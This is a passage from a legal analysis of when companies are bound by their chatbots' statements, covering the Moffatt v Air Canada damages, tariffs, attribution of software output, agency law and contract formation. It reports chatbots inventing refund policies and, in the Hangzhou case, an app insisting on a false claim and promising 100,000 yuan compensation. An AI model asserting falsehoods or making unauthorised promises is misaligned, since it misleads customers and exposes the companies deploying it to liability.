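Rivers began with the reliance measure, which, according to the decision, is usually calculated as the price paid minus the market value of what the person bought. Rivers accepted $380 as the "market value" of the bereavement fare for each flight because Air Canada was in the best position to prove a different figure and hadn't tried.

Rivers found that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 for the two flights, including taxes and charges. Moffatt actually paid $1,630.36, so Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada also wanted credit for a $200 coupon, but Moffatt said they had never accepted it, and the airline had no evidence that they had.

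The sums contain two small errors. The ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, and the discounted flight to Toronto comes to $464.23, where the decision has $474.23. On Rivers's own method the award should have been $670.88, or $20 more. (Moffatt had added up the ticket prices correctly, and Rivers "corrected" their figure by $10.)

The market-value formula also fits the facts badly. It works well for someone who buys a house after a false assurance about the roof, since the house is worth less than the buyer paid. Moffatt received two ordinary seats, and nothing suggested they were worth less than the airline's normal price. If they were worth that price, the formula gives a loss of zero. Rivers used the discounted fare instead, which measured the gap between what Moffatt paid and what the chatbot had led them to expect to pay. Contract damages are measured the same way.

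A strict reliance measure depends on what Moffatt would have done without the chatbot's answer. The possible results, using the corrected sums, are:

| Assumption | Moffatt's loss |
|---|---|
| Expectation measure: the airline gives the discount as the chatbot described | $670.88 |
| Reliance measure: Moffatt would have applied before booking and received the discount | $670.88 |
| Reliance measure: Moffatt would have stayed at home, and the flights were worth their normal price | $0 |
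| Reliance measure: Moffatt would have stayed at home, and the flights were worth what Moffatt would willingly have paid | Between $0 and $670.88 |
| Reliance measure: Moffatt would have stayed at home, with no deduction for the flights they took | $1,640.36 |

Rivers's finding that Moffatt would not have flown at full fare points to the rows in which they stayed at home. Refunding the whole price would then be too generous, because Moffatt did make the trip. To deduct the normal price would be harsh, since they had not been willing to pay it. Moffatt was willing to fly for about $970 but not for $1,640, so the flights were worth something between those figures to them. Their loss was therefore at most $670.88, and probably less. (This assumes that they expected to pay tax on top of the $380. If they thought the $380 included tax, as their own calculation suggests, the upper limit rises to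 about $880.)

There is a better justification for the award. If the chatbot had described the procedure correctly, Moffatt, who had already phoned about the price, would probably have applied before buying the tickets. Under Rule 110 of the tariff, the airline could have sold Moffatt a bereavement fare the same day if one was available. Moffatt would have had to prove the death first, but a funeral home's name and contact details would have been enough. On these facts, the chatbot's answer cost Moffatt the whole discount, so the reliance measure gives the same sum as the expectation measure. Rivers did not make this finding, but it is consistent with the finding that Moffatt would not have paid full fare.

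On this view, the two measures of damages match because the discount was real and the chatbot was wrong only about when to ask for it. They can differ when a chatbot invents a benefit that nobody could have obtained, as with the $900 refund. *Moffatt* is therefore a poor guide to how much a customer can recover in tort for a hallucinated promise.

### Could Moffatt have won in contract?

Moffatt's best contractual argument would have been that the chatbot's answer became a term of the sale when they bought each ticket. Air Canada would then have promised to reduce the price to the bereavement rate if Moffatt applied within 90 days.

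If the chatbot's words count as the airline's, the company communicated with the customer. It is less certain how a reasonable person would have understood the answer. It gave a deadline and a form, expressly included people who had already travelled, and came from the seller just before the sale. But it described an existing procedure and invited Moffatt to apply, without stating the amount or that the airline would approve the application. Air Canada could add that a reasonable customer would have followed the link.

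Moffatt's argument is slightly stronger. A recently bereaved customer who needs to fly the next day would naturally take the answer to mean that an eligible passenger who sends in the form on time will get the reduced rate. The missing amount does not defeat the argument, because the parties could have meant whatever bereavement fare the airline was charging for that flight, and the phone call is evidence of what that fare was. Rivers's finding that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another also helps answer the objection about the link, even though Rivers made that finding when deciding the tort claim.

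Belief and reliance are easier to establish. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the answer, and Moffatt's conduct supports this, since they asked about the price, bought a ticket the same day and applied within a week. Consideration is also easy to establish, because Moffatt paid for both tickets after receiving the answer.

Enman-Beech (2024), writing on the Obligations Discussion Group, also thought Air Canada's case was weak under general contract law. Moffatt could argue that the misstatement led them to buy the tickets without applying first, which cost them the difference in fares. They might also argue that Rule 110(D), which requires documents before the airline issues the ticket, never became part of their contract, because it was fine print that contradicted what the chatbot had expressly told them. Enman-Beech cited *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning*, an Ontario case that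 limits when a business can rely on harsh fine print it has not pointed out to the customer. But Enman-Beech deliberately did not consider the federal rules on airlines, which are probably the greater obstacle for Moffatt.

### The effect of airline tariffs

Unlike most businesses, a Canadian airline may not be free to honour a chatbot's generous mistake. Section 67(3) of Justice Canada's *Canada Transportation Act* (1996) bars an airline from applying any fare or condition to a domestic flight unless it appears in a published tariff that is in effect. Rule 110, which Air Canada had last revised in 2018, required the airline to sell bereavement tickets before travel and to receive the documents before issuing the tickets. The discount the chatbot described was not in the tariff.

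This weakens the argument from *Tilden*, because that case concerns terms that bind customers only because they agreed to them, whereas the Act restricts what the airline may charge whether or not the passenger has seen the tariff. In *Agency decision orders Swiss International Air Lines to provide compensation to passengers*, the Canadian Transportation Agency, the federal regulator, even described the tariff as the contract between the carrier and the passenger.

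A court could therefore refuse to enforce the chatbot's promise because the airline could not lawfully keep it. Or it could enforce the promise, reasoning that Parliament passed the rule largely to protect passengers and that an airline should not escape a promise because making it was illegal. Section 67(3) does not settle the matter, since it prohibits the airline from *applying* an unpublished fare but does not mention damages for a passenger who relied on one.

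The Canadian Transportation Agency could not have helped Moffatt much. Section 67.1, in the version then in force, reproduced in Justice Canada's *Canada Transportation Act* (2007), allowed it to order an airline to apply its tariff and to compensate passengers for expenses that resulted from a failure to apply it, but Moffatt complained that the airline had applied its tariff. The Agency's *Decision No. 1-C-A-2022* (2022) confirms that the Agency is not a court of general jurisdiction and can award compensation only within those limits.

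An earlier ruling, the Canadian Transportation Agency's *Decision No. 91-C-A-2021* (2021), shows that a tariff can protect an airline from liability for what its staff tell passengers. A family flying home from Mexico City discovered at check-in that their child's Canadian passport had expired. They said Air Canada employees had wrongly told them the child could travel on a Mexican passport with an electronic authorisation. The Agency held that the airline would not be liable even if its employees had said this, because its international tariff excluded liability for information employees gave about travel documents.

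Rule 110 contains no such exclusion for bereavement fares. If Air Canada had filed the rule in *Moffatt*, it would have been a serious answer to a contract claim, but in tort it would mainly have confirmed that the chatbot was wrong. Similarly, Rule 5(J) can explain why a representative's words did not change the fare, but it does not address the complaint that those words misled somebody. The airline's best reply in tort would have been that an award equal to the discount indirectly gives passengers what the Act does not allow an airline to give them directly.

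### Later decisions

Seven months after *Moffatt*, the same Civil Resolution Tribunal did hold an airline contractually bound by a promise, in *RA v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2024). Volcanic smoke had forced a flight from Hawaii to Vancouver to land in Victoria. A WestJet employee told a family to find a hotel and said the airline would reimburse their hotel, travel and food costs. WestJet then emailed them a choice between replacement flights and a refund of the "flight-only itinerary", and they chose the refund. WestJet later calculated that the family had missed only 1.16% of the distance and was owed $16.17.

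The tribunal gave the email its plain and ordinary meaning, which was a refund of the full $1,395.18, even though WestJet had never meant to pay that much. This was the objective test, although the tribunal did not call it that. The family had provided consideration by giving up the replacement flight, and the tribunal added that parties in British Columbia can agree to vary an existing contract even without fresh consideration. It also held WestJet to the employee's statement about expenses, despite limits in the company's policies, and ordered it to pay the remaining $430.80.

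CTV News' *Air Canada ordered to issue refund to B.C. woman* describes a similar ruling about $550 in baggage fees. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay the refund that its customer service department offered, "whether or not it was legally required". In both cases the promise came from the airline's staff or its emails after the passenger had bought a ticket, so neither shows that a chatbot's answer before a sale becomes a term of the contract. The tribunal in *RA* also did not consider whether an airline may lawfully promise more than its tariff allows. Still, a passenger with a clear written promise would have some reason to plead contract before this tribunal.

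The decision in *RA* does not mention *Moffatt*, and no Canadian decision up to late 2026 appears to have followed or distinguished it.

Hedley (2024), who started the thread on the Obligations Discussion Group, called *Moffatt* a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected it to be the first of many similar cases. The small sums involved may be one reason so few have followed. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether Air Canada would have been better off settling. A company that now faces an $800 claim over its chatbot can avoid both the cost of a defence and the publicity by paying.

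## Are a chatbot's words the company's words?

If a stranger on a travel forum writes that the airline's $900 fare is refundable, a customer may reasonably believe it and buy the ticket, but the airline has promised nothing. Courts use the objective test to interpret a party's own words and conduct. A court therefore has to decide whether the chatbot's answer was the airline's statement, a step lawyers call attribution, before it asks how a reasonable customer would have understood the answer.

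In *Moffatt*, the tribunal quickly attributed the chatbot's words to the airline by treating the chatbot as part of its website. That was enough for a claim about a careless statement, but a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and it is less clear that a company makes an offer when a program composes one that no employee has seen. Courts have mostly treated the program as the company's instrument, like a pen or a telephone. Some legislatures have enacted a similar rule, while several scholars would prefer to treat the program as the company's agent.

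### The car park with no attendant

In 1964 Francis Thornton drove to an automatic car park in the City of London. A notice outside listed the charges and added that customers parked at their own risk. As he reached the entrance, a traffic light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. When he came back for his car, he was severely injured in an accident for which the trial judge held him and the company equally to blame. The company relied on a condition that excluded its liability for injuries to customers. It displayed this condition on a pillar inside and stated in small print on the ticket that conditions applied.

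In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the England and Wales Court of Appeal ruled against the company. Lord Denning explained that when a customer deals only with a machine, the proprietor makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in the slot. At this car park, the notice contained the offer, and Thornton accepted it by driving up to the entrance, which made the light change. The ticket could not add a condition because it was issued after the contract was made.

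On this analysis the proprietor makes the offer and need not know that a customer has arrived. But only Denning adopted it. Lord Justice Megaw reserved his opinion on exactly when the parties made their contract, and ruled against the company because it had not given Thornton fair notice of the condition in time. Sir Gordon Willmer also left the timing open, and stressed that a customer cannot hand a ticket back to a machine.

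*Thornton* is an imperfect comparison for a chatbot because somebody at the company wrote the notice, and the machine only fixed the moment of acceptance. The case therefore better supports attributing to the company the answer of a scripted bot than the answer of a language model, which also composes the wording. Denning also contrasted the machine with a booking clerk. A customer may protest to the machine or even swear at it, he said, but "it will remain unmoved". A chatbot resembles the clerk in this respect, because it replies to protests and sometimes changes its answer. Courts in the older railway cases readily treated the ticket a clerk handed over as the company's offer.

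### Contracts made by software

In 2007 the High Court in London applied Denning's reasoning to a computer system. Software Solutions Partners supplied software that connected insurance brokers with insurers. According to a commentary by the law firm Allen & Overy, a broker entered a customer's details and the software provided matching policies from the participating insurers. The court said the insurer was holding out the software as the automatic medium for forming contracts. Once the broker had entered the data, the policy could bind the insurer without further action by anyone there.

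The case was about VAT. Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007) reports that Customs thought the software could assess and accept risks on the insurers' behalf, and decided that the supplier's services were not exempt. The supplier applied for judicial review. No insurer was trying to get out of a policy, so the case did not test what happens when software issues a policy that breaks the insurer's own rules.

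Singapore's Court of Appeal used the same reasoning in *Quoine v B2C2*, where trading programs had bought and sold cryptocurrency. As Allen & Overy explains, the court found that the parties had made contracts even though they did not know beforehand whether their programs would trade, how much or at what price. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. They could trade at a price that no person had chosen, but only by following rules that a person had fixed in advance.

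In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Bockhorst* (10th Cir. 1972), an American insurer tried to escape a policy that its computer had reinstated. Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. By the following Monday, several people at State Farm knew about the accident and doubted that Bockhorst had cover. Another department nevertheless put his payment through the computer, which issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, about 44 minutes before the accident.

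State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because the notice resulted from the inflexible workings of a computer. The court rejected this argument, saying that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and blamed the employees who had left out the relevant facts.

A chatbot case would be harder for the customer in two ways. First, State Farm's staff knew about the accident before the notice went out, and waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that he had not been covered at the time. The court could therefore say that the company had waived its right with full knowledge, whereas an airline may learn of its chatbot's promise only when the customer claims the refund. Second, the judges reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct, which fairly described State Farm's system but doesn't fit a language model, because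 nobody directs it to write a particular sentence.

The second difference does not help the company much. The company chose a tool whose output it cannot fully predict, wrote the instructions, supplied the policy documents and put the chatbot in front of customers, who control none of these things. If unpredictable output did not count as the company's words, a company could avoid its promises by choosing a less reliable program.

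### Statutes on electronic agents

English law has no general statute on contracts made by software, so the rules come mostly from cases. North American legislatures addressed the basic question around 2000.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that takes steps in a transaction, or responds to them, without a person's review. Under section 14, a person can make a contract by interacting with an electronic agent. The interaction of two electronic agents can also form a contract, even if no human knew of the resulting terms. The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool, despite the name. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' official comments treat what a person's electronic agent does as the person's own act. An airline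 in one of these states would find it very hard to argue that its chatbot's answer was not its own.

The narrower federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines when an action is attributable.

Canadian provinces have comparable statutes, many of them based on a uniform act from 1999. Under section 20 of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*, an individual and an electronic agent can form a contract by interacting. The section does not specify whose statement the program's output is, but a court would probably treat the program as the instrument of the business that uses it.

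The main international treaty is the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005). Article 12 recognises contracts between a person and an automated system, or between two such systems. The treaty came from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial law for countries to adopt. Its early work on automation focused on computers that exchanged orders and customers who ordered through a website. In the guide to its newest text, UNCITRAL (2025) says it wrote the earlier texts on the assumption that one or both parties programmed or operated the system, or had somebody do it for them. That assumption fits a company with its own order form better than one that rents a language model from a supplier.

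### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a legislature enacts it, but it is the most detailed set of rules on attribution and was written with AI in mind. Its definition of an automated system includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", and the guide lists interactive chatbots among the tools businesses use to negotiate. The rules cover negotiations as well as the final offer and acceptance. This matters for the $900 ticket because the customer reads the chatbot's answer before buying through the ordinary booking page.

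Under article 5, a court may not deny effect to an automated statement solely because no person reviewed it. Under article 7, the statement is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

The word "uses" could also cover the customer, who uses the chatbot by typing a question. Under the guide, the test is who has the strongest link to the particular output. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, who benefits from what it does, the nature of the contract and the usual practice of the trade. For a refund promise on an airline's website, these factors mostly point to the airline. A software supplier such as Sierra may run the system from day to day, but the guide says that operating a system as a service for others is not conclusive.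 The airline can still sue its supplier under their contract.

The same factors can show that an assistant's words are its user's rather than its developer's. If a tenant asks a general-purpose assistant to email their landlord agreeing to a higher rent, and lets it send the email, the tenant has used the assistant to make an offer, and the developer has not agreed to pay the rent.

Article 7 also provides that an unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to deny attribution, so an airline could not avoid attribution of the $900 promise merely by showing that the chatbot had invented it. But attribution does not decide whether the airline has to pay. The guide repeatedly separates attribution from the legal consequences of a statement, which it leaves to the rest of contract law.

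Article 8 is an optional provision for countries that want a special rule about surprising outputs. It stops the other party from relying on an output if the party behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that it was unexpected. According to the guide, a court could use this rule to hold that a term the system produced is not part of the contract.

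If the airline relied on article 8 to avoid the $900 refund, it would argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular sentence. The customer would reply that companies know language models invent policies. Each side has some support in the guide, which focuses on the particular output but also treats the information the company had about the system's design as relevant. Even if the airline won this argument, it would still have to satisfy the condition about the customer's knowledge. Airlines do sell refundable tickets, so a buyer who reads that this one is refundable has little reason to suspect an error. The buyer would have more reason if the chatbot offered to refund ten times the fare.

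The drafters disagreed about whether article 8 was needed. Some thought existing rules on mistake were enough and that a special rule might interfere with them, so UNCITRAL left the choice to each country. Kern argues that the UNCITRAL texts that preceded the Model Law do not deal with autonomous actions by AI.

Businesses can also agree between themselves whether an automated system's words count as the company's. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The draft covers only contracts between businesses. The default rule matters more for consumers, who have rarely agreed to anything so specific when they open a chat window.

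### Can software be an agent?

A company usually makes promises through people, and the law of agency decides when those promises bind it. Agency therefore seems a natural place to look for a rule about chatbots. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes an Australian definition of agency as one person's "authority or capacity" to create legal relations between a principal and others. The principal here would be the airline. An agent has actual authority if the principal gave it expressly, or if a court can infer it from the agent's position or the parties' conduct. Without it, an agent can still bind the principal through apparent authority, which Australian lawyers often call ostensible authority.

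The obvious objection is that a chatbot is not a person and so cannot be the company's agent. In American law, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary, agency arises when the principal and the agent both agree to it, and the agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty. A program cannot agree or owe duties, so the *Restatement* describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them and says that, "at present", they cannot be agents.

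Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reviews the scholarly debate and calls this position the apparent consensus. Anthony Bellia took the same side in 2001, arguing that if bots counted as agents with actual authority, the relationship would no longer be recognisable as agency. Shawn Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the treatment of unexpected outputs. Simon Chesterman objects on more practical grounds that a principal is not liable for what an agent does outside their actual or apparent authority, so agency would stop helping the customer just when the system did something unforeseen. Matthew Oliver similarly argues that a principal's liability in tort depends on how closely they control the agent, so an operator might escape liability by failing to control its program.

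Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that the law could treat such programs as "constructive agents", applying agency rules to them although they do not meet the usual definition of an agent. Lauren Scholz made a similar suggestion in 2017. Matthew Scherer answers the complaint that such programs are unpredictable by pointing out that agency law has always dealt with agents who use their own judgment and sometimes disobey. A human agent who ignores instructions can still bind the principal, so a chatbot's departure from the policy manual is a familiar problem.

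Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" on the control of AI systems, without choosing between the two camps or asking whether agency law legally applies to such systems. But Kolt points out that the *Restatement*'s words "at present" leave room for a different rule, and that the *Restatement* cites only one article for its position. Kolt thinks one way to reconcile the two sides is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for using agency law grows with the program's autonomy.

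*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) considers the question under Indian law, which codified the rules of agency in 1872. It concludes that a court would probably treat the system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound. An AI system cannot owe duties, so the law would have to place an agent's duties on someone else, such as the deployer.

The critics have the better argument about actual authority, which depends on a relationship between two persons, but their objection is weaker against apparent authority.

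### The company's own holding-out

The leading English case on apparent authority is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director acted as managing director of a property company although the board had never appointed him. He hired architects, and the company later refused to pay them. The company lost because the board had let him act as managing director. Lord Justice Diplock explained that a company is bound in this way only if people with actual authority to manage it represented that the agent had authority, and the outsider relied on that representation when making the contract.

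The representation therefore has to come from the company. If a chatbot writes "I am authorised to approve refunds", that sentence does not create apparent authority. The airline can create it by putting the chatbot on its support page under its own name and inviting customers to ask about fares. Hoyle made this point about Air Canada, and it answers much of the objection about consent, because apparent authority does not depend on what the company and the speaker agreed. It can exist even when the company has privately forbidden the speaker to make the promise.

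A court would still have to extend the doctrine a little, because the decided cases concern human or corporate agents. It might prefer to say that the airline has represented the answers in the chat window as its own. That reasoning is very close to what Denning said about the owner of a ticket machine, and it avoids the question of whether software can be an agent.

The two approaches usually lead to the same result. Suppose an airline's chatbot agrees to sell a customer one of its aircraft for $900. Under the instrument approach, the words are the airline's, but no reasonable customer would take them as a serious offer. Under apparent authority, the airline never suggested that its support chat could sell aircraft, so it has not made an offer. Confidential limits make no difference under either approach, because an instruction to offer refunds only for defective products cannot affect how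 things look to a customer who has never seen it.

Treating a chatbot as an agent and treating it as an instrument can lead to different results when the company has published a limit on its representatives' powers, as Air Canada did in Rule 5(J) of its tariff. If the chatbot is an agent, a customer who knows that rule can hardly claim that it appeared to have power to change the fare terms. But if it is an instrument, the airline itself is speaking, and a rule about its representatives' powers does not obviously apply. A company that wants to rely on such a rule therefore has a reason to call its chatbot an agent, while the customer has a reason to call it an instrument. Courts in England and Canada are more likely to adopt the instrument approach, since it fits the existing cases and does not require a new kind of agent.

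### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The main authority against attribution comes from China. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used a general-purpose AI app to look up a university for his sibling's college application, and it gave him false information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the campus did not exist, but Li's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (2026) reports that the campus was real and the app gave the wrong location. When Liang objected, the app repeated the claim, said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after Liang showed it official admissions documents.

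He then followed the app's advice about the court and claimed 9,999 yuan from the developer, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the app's promise of compensation was binding. The court dismissed the whole claim, and neither side appealed. Some reports date the decision to January 2026, when it became widely known. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a detailed account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites a notice that the court published on 29 December.

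The court held that the AI system could not itself make a legally effective promise, because under Chinese law only natural persons, legal persons and certain unincorporated organisations can declare an intention with legal effect. The court also found that the promise was not the developer's, because the app was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the developer had used it as a tool to preset or convey an intention to pay compensation. Sixth Tone reports that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. Finally, the court held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, given how uncertain the output of generative AI is and how people generally regard it.

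The app's lack of legal status shows only that Liang could not treat the app as the party that owed him money. A ticket machine has no legal status either, and its owner can still make contracts through it. The finding that the developer had not spoken through the app is the real obstacle for customers elsewhere.

The tort claim failed too. The court required proof of fault, and found that the developer had taken the usual technical measures and warned users about inaccurate answers. It also found that the false information had not affected Liang's later decisions, so he had suffered no actual harm.

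### Would the ruling protect a retailer?

Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reads the decision to mean that AI cannot act as an agent or representative and that hallucinated promises do not bind providers. On that broad reading, the ruling would also cover an airline's service bot. CTILS reports a narrower finding that, in the specific circumstances of the case, the promise was not the developer's.

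For attribution, those circumstances differ from a retailer's in important ways. The developer in Hangzhou offered a program that would discuss almost anything, and Liang asked it about a university the developer did not run. Nothing suggests that the developer offered the app to negotiate compensation. A retailer installs a service bot to tell customers about the retailer's own prices, returns and refunds, and gives it the company's policies to work from. Such a bot is much easier to describe as a tool for conveying the company's intentions. The court also considered how people normally do business, and customers normally expect a shop's help desk to know the shop's refund policy.

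A retailer could still argue from the court's wording. CTILS describes the missing evidence as evidence of a *specific* intention to pay compensation, and no retailer specifically intends a refund that its chatbot has made up. On this reading, a scripted answer would be attributed to the company but a hallucination would not, even if the two looked identical to the customer. That would be hard to accept in England or Canada, because it makes attribution depend on what the company privately meant, which the objective test excludes. It also conflicts with article 7 of the Model Law, under which an unexpected output can still be attributed to the company.

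The actual result in Hangzhou is consistent with both. Under article 7, a court could well find that the developer was not using its app for the purpose of offering compensation. An English court could reach the same result through apparent authority, since the developer had done nothing to suggest that the app could commit the developer's money, and the app's own assurance would not count. An English court would also have asked what Liang gave in exchange for the promise, since he was not buying anything when the app made it.

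The ruling is a single first-instance decision, and the full judgment was still unpublished when King & Wood Mallesons wrote about it in February 2026. It does not bind courts in England or Canada. It is good evidence of how a court might treat a general-purpose assistant that makes a wild promise, but weak evidence of how one might treat a service bot that misstates its owner's terms.

The difficult cases lie between these two. Sixth Tone mentions an AI that offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date for the signing. The deal never happened. Unlike the wager with Liang, this offer was for a business deal with the company itself, but the company had apparently not deployed its assistant to sign up poets. Another difficult case is a subscriber who asks a general-purpose assistant whether their subscription to it is refundable. The developer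 may have a separate support bot for such questions, but if it lets the assistant answer them under the company's name, the subscriber can fairly say that the developer is using the assistant as a help desk. The argument for attribution is then nearly as strong as it is against the airline.

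## When would a reasonable customer take a chatbot's answer as a promise?

Even if a court treats the chatbot's words as the airline's own, the customer must still show that a reasonable person would have taken them as a promise. Companies often tell customers things that nobody would take as promises, such as slogans and rough estimates. Courts separate promises from other statements using tests that long predate chatbots. They ask whether the company made an offer or only invited the customer to bargain, whether a statement became a term of the contract, whether anyone could have taken it seriously, and whether it was definite enough to enforce.

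### Offers and invitations to bargain

An advert that names a price is usually not an offer. In *Partridge v Crittenden* (1968), Arthur Partridge advertised bramblings, a kind of wild finch, in a magazine at 25 shillings each. He was charged with unlawfully offering wild birds for sale. The High Court ruled in his favour because the advert was an invitation to treat, meaning it invited readers to make offers that he could accept or refuse. Lord Parker thought this made business sense, because if the advert had been an offer, everybody who sent money would have had a contract, however few birds Partridge owned.

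The Court of Appeal's *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892) is the famous exception. The company sold a device that was supposed to prevent influenza, and its advert promised £100 to anyone who used the device three times a day for two weeks and still caught the disease. Mrs Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company replied that the advert was only sales talk. Lord Justice Bowen read it "in its plain meaning, as the public would understand it", and found an offer, because it named a sum, set out what readers had to do to earn it, and said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. The company also argued that no sensible business would promise so much without any way of checking how people used the device. Bowen answered that a business probably makes extravagant promises because they pay, and that their extravagance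 is no reason not to hold the business to them.

A chat is often closer to *Carlill* than to *Partridge*, because limited stock is mostly not a problem when a chatbot writes to one customer about one ticket or one car. An American court relied on a similar point in 1957, after a Minneapolis store advertised a single fur stole for $1, first come, first served. The court held that even this newspaper advert was an offer, because it was clear and definite and left nothing to negotiate.

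A precise sum for a particular item therefore suggests an offer, whereas "fares from $600" invites the customer to keep talking. A deadline such as "this price is good until midnight" has the same effect, since it makes little sense unless the company means to honour the price until then. (The company can normally still withdraw earlier, unless the customer gave something for the promise to wait.)

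An instruction to act is stronger evidence than either. If the chatbot writes "Reply YES to accept", it has told the customer how to make the contract, and Bowen said the other party need only follow the method the offeror has indicated. If it writes "Upload a photo of the damage and we will credit you $50", the customer can accept just by sending the photo, as Mrs Carlill accepted by using the smoke ball.

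In the $900 example, the parties make their contract when the customer buys the ticket through the booking page, so the chatbot's answer is probably not an offer. The answer matters because it may have become one of the contract's terms.

### Terms and representations

Two English cases about second-hand cars show how courts decide whether a factual statement is a term. In *Oscar Chess Ltd v Williams* (1956), a Court of Appeal case, Williams traded in a Morris towards a new car. He told the dealer the Morris was a 1948 model and showed its registration book, which gave that year, and the dealer allowed him £290 for it. Eight months later the dealer learned from the manufacturer that the car dated from 1939, which made it worth only £175, and sued Williams for the £115 difference.

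Lord Justice Denning asked whether an "intelligent bystander" would reasonably infer that Williams had guaranteed the year. Both sides must have realised that Williams did not personally know when the car was made and was relying on the book, so his statement was one of belief rather than a promise. The court ruled against the dealer by two to one.

In *Dick Bentley Productions Ltd & Anor v Harold Smith (Motors) Ltd* (1965), a car dealer told a customer that a car had done only 20,000 miles since it received a replacement engine and gearbox. It had done far more. The dealer wasn't dishonest, but he could have asked the maker for the car's history and didn't. The Court of Appeal held that his statement was a promise, and the customer recovered £400.

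Denning gave the leading judgment in this case too. He said that when one party makes a statement to persuade the other to enter a contract, and succeeds, a court can infer a promise. The speaker can rebut the inference by showing that he was not at fault and that it would be unreasonable to hold him to his words.

An airline describing its own refund rules is much more like the dealer in *Dick Bentley* than like Williams, the private seller in *Oscar Chess*. It wrote the rules and can look them up, while the customer may find them hard to follow. The airline can also make its chatbot's answer true by paying the refund, whereas the dealer could not change the car's mileage. Denning noted in *Oscar Chess* that courts also readily find a promise when a seller speaks about something within his own control.

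The same chatbot can also pass on information about rules the airline does not control. If it tells a passenger that Canadians need no visa for Japan, a bystander would be less likely to infer a guarantee.

The wording also matters. "It looks like this fare is refundable, but please check the fare rules" resembles Denning's example of a seller who says "I believe it is a 1948 Morris". "Yes, you'll get the full $900 back" is much closer to his other example, a seller who says "I guarantee" it. A company might compare a link beneath the answer to Williams's registration book, because both show where the information came from. The comparison fails if the link leads to the company's own page, since Williams had not written the registration book.

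The company could also try to use Denning's exception by proving that it had tested its chatbot carefully. But it would still have to show that holding it to the answer would be unreasonable, which is difficult if its own files already contained the correct rule.

In 1913 the House of Lords warned courts not to find a promise where there was only an innocent misstatement, and Lord Justice Hodson repeated the warning in *Oscar Chess*. A customer who mentions refunds in passing has a weaker case than one who writes "I'll only book if I can cancel" and buys after the chatbot says yes.

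### Jokes and vague assurances

In *Blue v Ashley* (Leggatt, 2017), the High Court in London had to decide whether a remark in a pub had created a debt of millions of pounds. In January 2013 Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, was drinking with three bankers and Jeffrey Blue, a consultant to the company. Ashley said he would pay Blue £15 million if Blue could get the company's share price from about £4 to £8. The shares later passed £8, and Blue sued for £14 million.

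Ashley's words, taken literally, were a clear promise, but Leggatt was "quite sure" that nobody would reasonably have understood them as a serious offer. The group had met so that the bankers could get to know Ashley, not to discuss Blue's pay. Everyone was laughing. They had settled on £10 million when a banker came back from the toilet and suggested £20 million, so Ashley split the difference at £15 million. Even £2.5 million would have been ten times what Blue earned in a year, and nobody could seriously have thought that one consultant could double a share price. According to the case summary *Blue v Ashley (Judgment)*, Leggatt concluded that even Blue had thought it was a joke at the time and had talked himself into believing otherwise.

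Most of these points would help a customer who sues over a service chatbot's promise. A company opens its chat window to deal with bookings and refunds, so the setting is commercial. Refunding a $900 fare also makes commercial sense, because airlines do it every day. And a chat leaves an exact record, whereas Leggatt had to reconstruct the conversation from people's memories of a night spent drinking.

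That record can also hurt the customer. Language models tend to follow the user's tone, so a customer who starts by joking may get a joking promise in return, and a court would read it in the light of the whole exchange. If a chatbot agrees to pay a customer $1 million for spotting a spelling mistake, the company hardly needs a lawyer. (A price that is merely much too low is harder, because the result may depend on whether the customer knew it was an error.)

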